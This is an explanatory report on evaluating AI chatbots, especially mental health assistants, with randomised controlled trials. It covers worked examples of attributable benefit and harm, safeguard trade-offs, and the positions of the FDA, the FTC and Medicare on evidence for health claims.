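An employer that can't give everyone a tool at once can draw lots for who gets it first. Nobody has to go without the tool permanently, and managers can't give it first to the people they expect to do best. Paskov and colleagues include such phased rollouts among the remedies for the difficulties the experts described.

Suppose a company has 30 teams and randomly picks ten to get an assistant in January, ten in March and ten in May. The company can then measure up to four months of use before the last ten start. Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individuals if colleagues share prompts or help each other. The waiting teams may still buy their own AI subscriptions or put off work until the tool arrives, so the company should record what they do.

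### Testing one feature

Researchers can also give everyone a product and randomise one part of it. This suits people who already use AI, because nobody has to stop using it and both groups have a product they can expect to help them.

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can’t Help*, did this with a chatbot that gives people feedback on their food diaries. Of the 87 people who joined, 81 completed the seven-week study. One group got the chatbot's original fixed messages. A second group got messages that a language model had reworded to make them more varied. A third group got the reworded messages and counselling from a language model about problems such as eating under stress.

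The average gap between what people ate and their calorie targets fell from 26.7% to 23.4% in the group with counselling, and from 22.0% to 21.3% in the group with fixed messages. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.38).

Li and colleagues compared the three groups on calories and five nutrients, which makes 18 comparisons. One was significant at the 5% level, about what we would expect from chance alone. They found no significant differences in mood. People with counselling used the chatbot on more days than those with fixed messages, but the chatbot also offered them counselling every Friday.

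In an earlier test, crowd workers had preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals, but the better wording did not detectably improve diet.

The trial had only about 27 people in each group, so a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and could have missed a smaller but useful benefit. The trial also used Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now well out of date, and the counselling didn't use people's food diaries. A newer model with access to the diaries might do better. The trial also doesn't show whether the chatbot as a whole improves people's diets, because all three groups had it.

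### What a credible claim should include

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials. Under the guidelines, researchers should fix the model version, record who uses AI in each group, and have the work graded by people who don't know which group it came from. The main analysis should compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they followed their instructions (intention to treat), with a separate estimate for those who did.

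The guidelines also set a threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for most new claims about AI's effects. The loneliness result from the ChatGPT trial would not meet it. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes trials larger and more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 175 people per group at the usual threshold and about 300 at the stricter one. The guidelines are a starting point, since nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

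Fixing the model version can also mean testing a product people will no longer get, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. If a company updates its product every month, researchers could let the updates happen and record their dates, as long as the company describes the result as the effect of the changing product.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its chatbot relieves depression in adults who can already use ChatGPT. A credible trial could look like this:

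| Requirement | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Named comparison | Randomly assigns 1,000 adults with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more to its chatbot or a journaling app. Both groups can keep using other AI and treatment, and report what they use. |
| Preregistered outcome | Publishes its analysis plan before recruiting, with the difference in PHQ-9 scores at 12 weeks as the main result. |
| Follow-up of quitters | Sends everyone the final questionnaire, phones those who don't answer, and reports how many are missing from each group and how far they could change the result. |
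| Harms in both groups | Asks both groups the same questions about worsening symptoms, self-harm, emergency care and time spent with friends. |
| Duration | Offers the products for 12 weeks and measures everyone again at six months. |
| Model version | Names the model and its settings, and records the date of every change. |
| Independent access to data | Gives anonymised scores and the analysis code to outside researchers it doesn't pay, who can publish without its approval. |

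If 430 people in each group answer at 12 weeks and scores have a standard deviation of 6, the trial can measure the difference to within about 0.8 points. It could still miss rare harms. Even if none of the 500 chatbot users experienced a particular serious harm, its true rate could be up to about 0.6%.

The company could then say: "Among adults with at least moderate depression symptoms, people offered version 3 of our chatbot had PHQ-9 scores 1.5 points lower after 12 weeks than people offered a journaling app (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.3)." Beside that sentence, it should publish how many people in each group got worse. If it replaced the model or started selling the chatbot to teenagers, it would need new evidence before making the same claim.

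## How overstated benefits change decisions about safety

Developers, regulators and purchasers weigh an assistant's benefits against its harms and costs, usually before anyone has run a trial like the one just described. If they overestimate the benefits, they may accept too much harm and reject worthwhile safeguards.

Suppose 100,000 people use a mental health chatbot for a year and 40% of them improve. A before-after study would show 40,000 improvements. But 32,000 users would have improved without the chatbot, so it is responsible for only 8,000. It also seriously harms 500 users.

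The developer is considering a safeguard that ends risky conversations and refers the user to a person. It would prevent 250 of the 500 harms, but it would irritate some people, and use would fall by 10%.

| | Using the before-after figure | Using the attributable benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements without the safeguard | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Improvements lost with the safeguard | 4,000 | 800 |
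| Serious harms prevented | 250 | 250 |
| Improvements lost per harm prevented | 16 | 3.2 |

If the developer thinks one serious harm is as bad as losing 10 improvements, it will reject the safeguard based on the first figure and accept it based on the second.

The developer needs only a rough estimate of how many users would have improved without the assistant. Preventing 250 harms justifies losing up to 2,500 improvements, which is 25% of the 10,000 people who would leave. Since 40% of users improve, the safeguard is worth having as long as more than 15% would have improved anyway.

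The decision to release the chatbot is less sensitive to overstated benefits in this example. The 500 harms are as bad as losing 5,000 improvements, so even 8,000 improvements outweigh them. But if 36% of users would have improved anyway, the chatbot would be responsible for only 4,000 improvements, and releasing it without the safeguard would do more harm than good.

This highly simplified example counts every improvement equally, whether somebody sleeps a little better or recovers from severe depression, and there is no agreed way to decide how many improvements equal one serious harm. It also assumes that the safeguard doesn't change how well the chatbot works for those who stay, and that those who leave are typical. If those who leave benefited most, the safeguard would prevent more improvements, but they would have to benefit at about three times the average rate to reverse the decision.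 They might also find better help elsewhere or switch to a more dangerous chatbot.

### Harms also need a counterfactual

The 500 harms in the example are ones the chatbot caused. In practice, a developer is more likely to know how many users had a crisis than how many of those crises the chatbot caused. People who don't use chatbots have crises too, and someone who opens an app at an especially bad time is already at higher risk than usual.

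Suppose 500 users had a crisis, but 400 of them would have had one anyway. The chatbot then caused 100, and a safeguard that prevents half of those prevents 50. At a cost of 800 improvements, that is 16 per harm prevented, so the developer should reject it. The uncorrected figures also gave 16, because they overstated benefits and harms by the same factor of five. Correcting only the benefits would lead to the wrong decision. (A safeguard that refers people to a crisis line may also prevent crises the chatbot had no part in, and these count in its favour.)

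Much of the evidence of harm has no comparison group. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met with outside advisers to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients who had wanted more contact with other people but whose relationships with AI tools undermined that aim. Some of these patients might have stayed isolated even without AI.

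Two academics at the meeting presented research in which language models gave unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide. Researchers don't need a control group to know that a chatbot shouldn't help a user self-harm. But such tests can't show how many users get dangerous answers, or how many come to harm because of them.

Before-after studies can also understate harm. A user who ends up in hospital is unlikely to fill in the final questionnaire. Average scores can also improve even when the chatbot is slowing people's recovery. Researchers often exclude people at high risk of suicide, as the Ash team did, but those people may use the product after its release. When a paper doesn't mention serious incidents, there may have been none, or nobody may have looked for them.

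A trial large enough to detect a benefit can be too small to detect a serious harm. Suppose 0.2% of people have a crisis without the chatbot and 0.7% have one with it, which means 500 extra cases among 100,000 users. A trial would need about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, but only about 560 per group for the same chance of detecting an increase from 32% to 40% in the share of people who improve.

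Evidence that a safeguard works can have the same weakness. A company that adds a safeguard after an unusually bad month will probably see fewer incidents the next month even if the safeguard does nothing. If the company is unsure whether the safeguard helps, it could introduce it for a random half of users first.

A chatbot can also do harm by replacing better care. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that generative AI tools could divert people from proven treatments. Someone who skips therapy and improves a little with a chatbot would look like a success in a before-after study.

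A trial can miss this too. Suppose the 32% in the example comes from a control group that got no treatment, but 10% of real users would have started therapy if they hadn't found the chatbot, and 60% of those would have improved. Without the chatbot, 34.8% of users would then have improved, so it is responsible for 5,200 improvements instead of 8,000. Exaggerated claims make this problem worse by giving people a reason to choose the chatbot over therapy. But many users have no therapist to give up, and a chatbot may persuade some people to see one.

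### Evidence at the FDA meeting

By the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The agency asked its advisers to consider an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. In the scenario, a patient had consistently refused therapy but was willing to try software.

Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot AI in the public session. According to the company's slides, 72% of Ash users became less lonely over ten weeks and 75% felt more socially connected. The slides included no figures for a comparison group.

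The 72% should be compared with the share of users whose scores would improve with an inert app. If scores drift at random, about half of users will have a better score the second time, ignoring ties. For the inert depression app described earlier, which admitted only people above a cut-off, the share would be about 66%. Ash's users did not have to be lonely to join the study, so regression to the mean should be weaker for loneliness, but natural recovery and expectations could also raise the share. Ash may well have made some people less lonely, but probably far fewer than 72%.

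Slingshot concluded on its last slide that "Benefits of access outweigh residual, low risk". To show this, it would need to estimate how many people Ash had helped and how many it had harmed, but the slides included neither estimate. Hull also argued that wellness products like Ash could remain low-risk under existing FDA guidance and should not face overly prescriptive new rules.

Slingshot accepts that some safeguards should reduce use. Its design principles include discouraging extensive use and encouraging time with other people. In one example, a tired user wants to keep talking at 3 a.m., and Ash suggests rest, whereas another AI offers more topics. The company chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Ash responds this way.

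Other speakers disagreed about how good the evidence was. Nicholas Jacobson presented the randomised trial of Therabot, which had found strong improvements. Trainum said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Both could be right only if a single waitlist trial in which staff read the messages does not count as high-quality evidence.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says only that waitlists "may not be ideal", but in the longer summary, committee members supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". They also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function, and a count of the times a device missed signs of danger. They suggested testing the device with clinicians overseeing it at first, and with less supervision later.

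A waitlist isn't irrelevant to the FDA's scenario, because a patient who refuses therapy may otherwise get no treatment.

The committee thought the risks would be higher if the device were available without a prescription, and higher still if it also diagnosed people. For such uses, it wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period. This advice concerned a hypothetical product and created no new requirements.

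### Advertising claims and wellness products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against misleading advertising, issued its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* in 2022. Under the guidance, companies need evidence for any objective claim before they advertise it. For health benefits, including those of apps, this generally means randomised controlled trials in humans. FTC staff expect companies to compare treated people with a control group, not just show that the treated people improved.

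They also write that surveys of customers' experiences are never enough. In one example, a supplement advert accurately reports that over 75% of customers noticed better memory, but this doesn't support the claim that the supplement improves memory.

Another example is an advert for infant formula that includes a chart of how long babies with colic cry. Crying decreases over the first 12 weeks of life whatever the babies drink, but readers are likely to think the formula caused the decrease. A chart of falling depression scores among a chatbot's users could mislead people in the same way.

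A company also cannot solve the problem by calling its evidence "promising", "preliminary" or a "pilot", because consumers are likely to take these words as praise.

Under this standard, FTC staff weigh the cost of research along with the value of a truthful claim, so that the expense of studies doesn't keep useful information from consumers. They also consider what happens if the claim is false, including whether people might give up a more effective treatment. They accept high-quality observational evidence when experts consider it adequate and trials are not feasible. That exception would be hard to use for depression chatbots, since researchers have already run many trials of them.

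The guidance does not have the force of law, and some lawyers think it goes too far. The law firm Kelley Drye objects in *Misguided* that the FTC replaced a flexible standard with one that only randomised trials can meet. The firm overlooks the exception for observational evidence, although that exception is narrow.

Xlear, which sells a sinus product, went to court to challenge the FTC's standard for substantiating health claims. A federal judge dismissed the case as premature, without deciding whether the FTC has the authority to impose the standard, according to *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026). The guidance therefore stands for now. Debevoise's *FTC Developments Impacting Healthcare Enforcement and False Advertising Challenges* (2026) predicts closer scrutiny of health claims, partly because the FTC has set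 up a healthcare task force.

Makers of coding tools and tutors also need evidence for objective claims, such as how much time a product saves, but randomised trials are generally expected only for health claims.

The FDA's requirements depend more on what a product is for. By law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. A company may be able to sell a chatbot for everyday stress without FDA authorisation, but it would ordinarily need authorisation to sell the same chatbot as a treatment for depression.

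Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the revision adds flexibility in some areas but is not a wholesale change, while Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of new ambiguities.

The exclusion is based on the product's intended use, even though the risk also depends on who uses it. Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR told the FDA's advisers that the two categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Ash's website says the app isn't designed to treat disorders or handle emergencies, but people with more serious problems may use it anyway.

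A developer can avoid the FDA's evidence requirements by promising less, even if people use the product in much the same way. The FTC's standard still applies to any health benefit the developer advertises.

### What purchasers pay for

A purchaser who relies on before-after results can badly misjudge a product's value. If an insurer pays $50 for each of the 100,000 users in the example, it spends $5 million. That is $125 for each improvement counted by the before-after comparison, but $625 for each improvement the chatbot caused. A rival service that costs $400 for each improvement it causes would look more expensive than the chatbot even though it is cheaper.

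The Peterson Health Technology Institute assesses digital health products for insurers, employers and health systems. Reviewers for its *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety Evaluation* (2025) looked for randomised trials, other controlled trials and observational studies, and rated each study's risk of bias. They collected changes over time and differences between groups, and looked for adverse events and crises, including suicide attempts.

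Caroline Pearson presented the institute's findings at the FDA meeting. Self-guided tools and tools that combine software with human care were effective for people with mild to moderate symptoms who weren't getting other treatment. Self-guided tools generally saved money, while the combined tools increased total spending.

John Torous, one of the FDA's advisers, was concerned that many of the studies had used waitlists or other inactive controls. Pearson agreed that the concern was valid. She said the institute had already separated its results by type of control group, and she offered to share them. The institute's search also covered only studies published from 2018 to 2024, so it can't have included many trials of generative AI. A purchaser can't assume that a new chatbot will do as well or save as much as the older tools.

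In July 2026 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, launched ACCESS, a ten-year test of paying directly for improvement. A provider can earn up to $180 for a patient's first year of care for depression or anxiety, according to *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The provider gets the full payment for outcomes if at least half of its patients meet their targets. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes the main targets for these conditions as minimum improvements on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7.

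Under the rules, patients who drop out count as failures, so a provider can't improve its results by losing touch with people who are doing badly.

But the payment formula measures change from baseline, so providers also get credit for regression to the mean and natural recovery. If the target were a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9, about 29% of the inert app's users would reach it in six weeks. A year leaves more time for natural recovery. Providers treating depression or anxiety can also report a success up to 180 days early, and it still counts if the patient later gets worse, so patients whose symptoms come and go have more chances to count as successes.

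Medicare may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group that keeps its usual access to care. This could show whether ACCESS works overall, but not necessarily which products work.

Companies are already promising savings from the programme. Limbic, which makes the therapy app in the NHS study, addresses *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* to groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for their patients' Medicare costs. It offers to search claims data for the patients who would benefit most, and tells these groups that by 2028 they will be able to show "two years of avoided acute use". If the search selects people who were recently in hospital, their hospital use will probably fall anyway, as it did in Camden.

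### Whether to wait for trials

Many people need help now and can't get it, and a trial may delay a product that would help them. Some will use a general-purpose chatbot in the meantime. Jacobson urged the FDA to consider this unregulated use and to support products designed for mental health. Founders of small companies told the committee that slow or unpredictable regulation makes it hard to bring products to market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026) that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to beneficial tools.

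Delay does deprive users of some benefit, but overstating the benefit exaggerates the loss. In the example, a year's use without the safeguard produces 8,000 improvements and harms as bad as losing 5,000 improvements, for a net gain of 3,000. A developer using the before-after figure would calculate a net gain of 35,000, so the loss from a year's delay would seem almost 12 times as large as it is.

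The developer also doesn't know in advance how well the chatbot works. Suppose there is an equal chance that it is responsible for 8,000 improvements a year or only 2,000, with 500 serious harms in either case. A one-year trial would reveal which is true. These are the net gains over five years, measured in improvements:

| Plan | If it causes 8,000 a year | If it causes 2,000 a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
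| Release now and never test | +15,000 | −15,000 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then release only if it works | +12,000 | 0 | +6,000 |
| Release now, test for a year, withdraw it if it fails | +15,000 | −3,000 | +6,000 |

Testing is very useful here, whether or not the developer delays the release. Releasing during the test does as well on average as waiting, but only because the possible first-year gain and loss are equal, and only if the company would actually withdraw a popular product. If the possible loss were larger, waiting would be better. The safeguard would also make an early release less risky by cutting the first-year loss in the bad case from 3,000 to 700.

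The FDA is trying a version of the third plan. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies can ask to supply unauthorised devices to ACCESS providers while they collect data. The devices must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety, and expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. The consultancy Innolitics reports that Limbic's generative AI product Unpacked is already on the US market through the pilot.

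The FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals and a statistical analysis plan, but doesn't specifically list a control group. Without control groups, the pilot could produce plenty of before-and-after data but little evidence that the products caused any benefit.

This also matters for future rules. In August 2026, the FDA requested comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change any policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work if the monitoring includes a comparison group. Without one, the benefit could remain uncertain for as long as the product is in use.

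People also argue against requiring trials because models change quickly, but those changes weaken the developer's own evidence too. A company can't reasonably cite last year's users as evidence that its product works while dismissing last year's trial because the model has changed.

Speakers at the FDA meeting drew different conclusions from this problem. Jacobson proposed that developers test their systems continually while the FDA audits their methods. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate products that keep changing. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted developers to study how a model's behaviour might drift before the FDA authorises it, and warned that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

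A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence when more is at stake. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the evidence expected in the FDA's paper increases with how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. The agency's advisers were likewise more comfortable with a chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They wanted large, well-controlled trials before doctors prescribed one to children.

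Under this approach, a company could release a low-risk relaxation app after basic safety tests, as long as it didn't claim to treat anxiety. It would need evidence from randomised trials to make that claim, and much more evidence to offer a chatbot that treats severe depression without a clinician.

Adding a safeguard can require less evidence than releasing a product, especially when the safeguard reduces benefits only slightly. In the original example, the safeguard would have to prevent only 80 serious harms to justify losing 800 improvements, so the developer could adopt it without knowing whether it would prevent 100 or 400.
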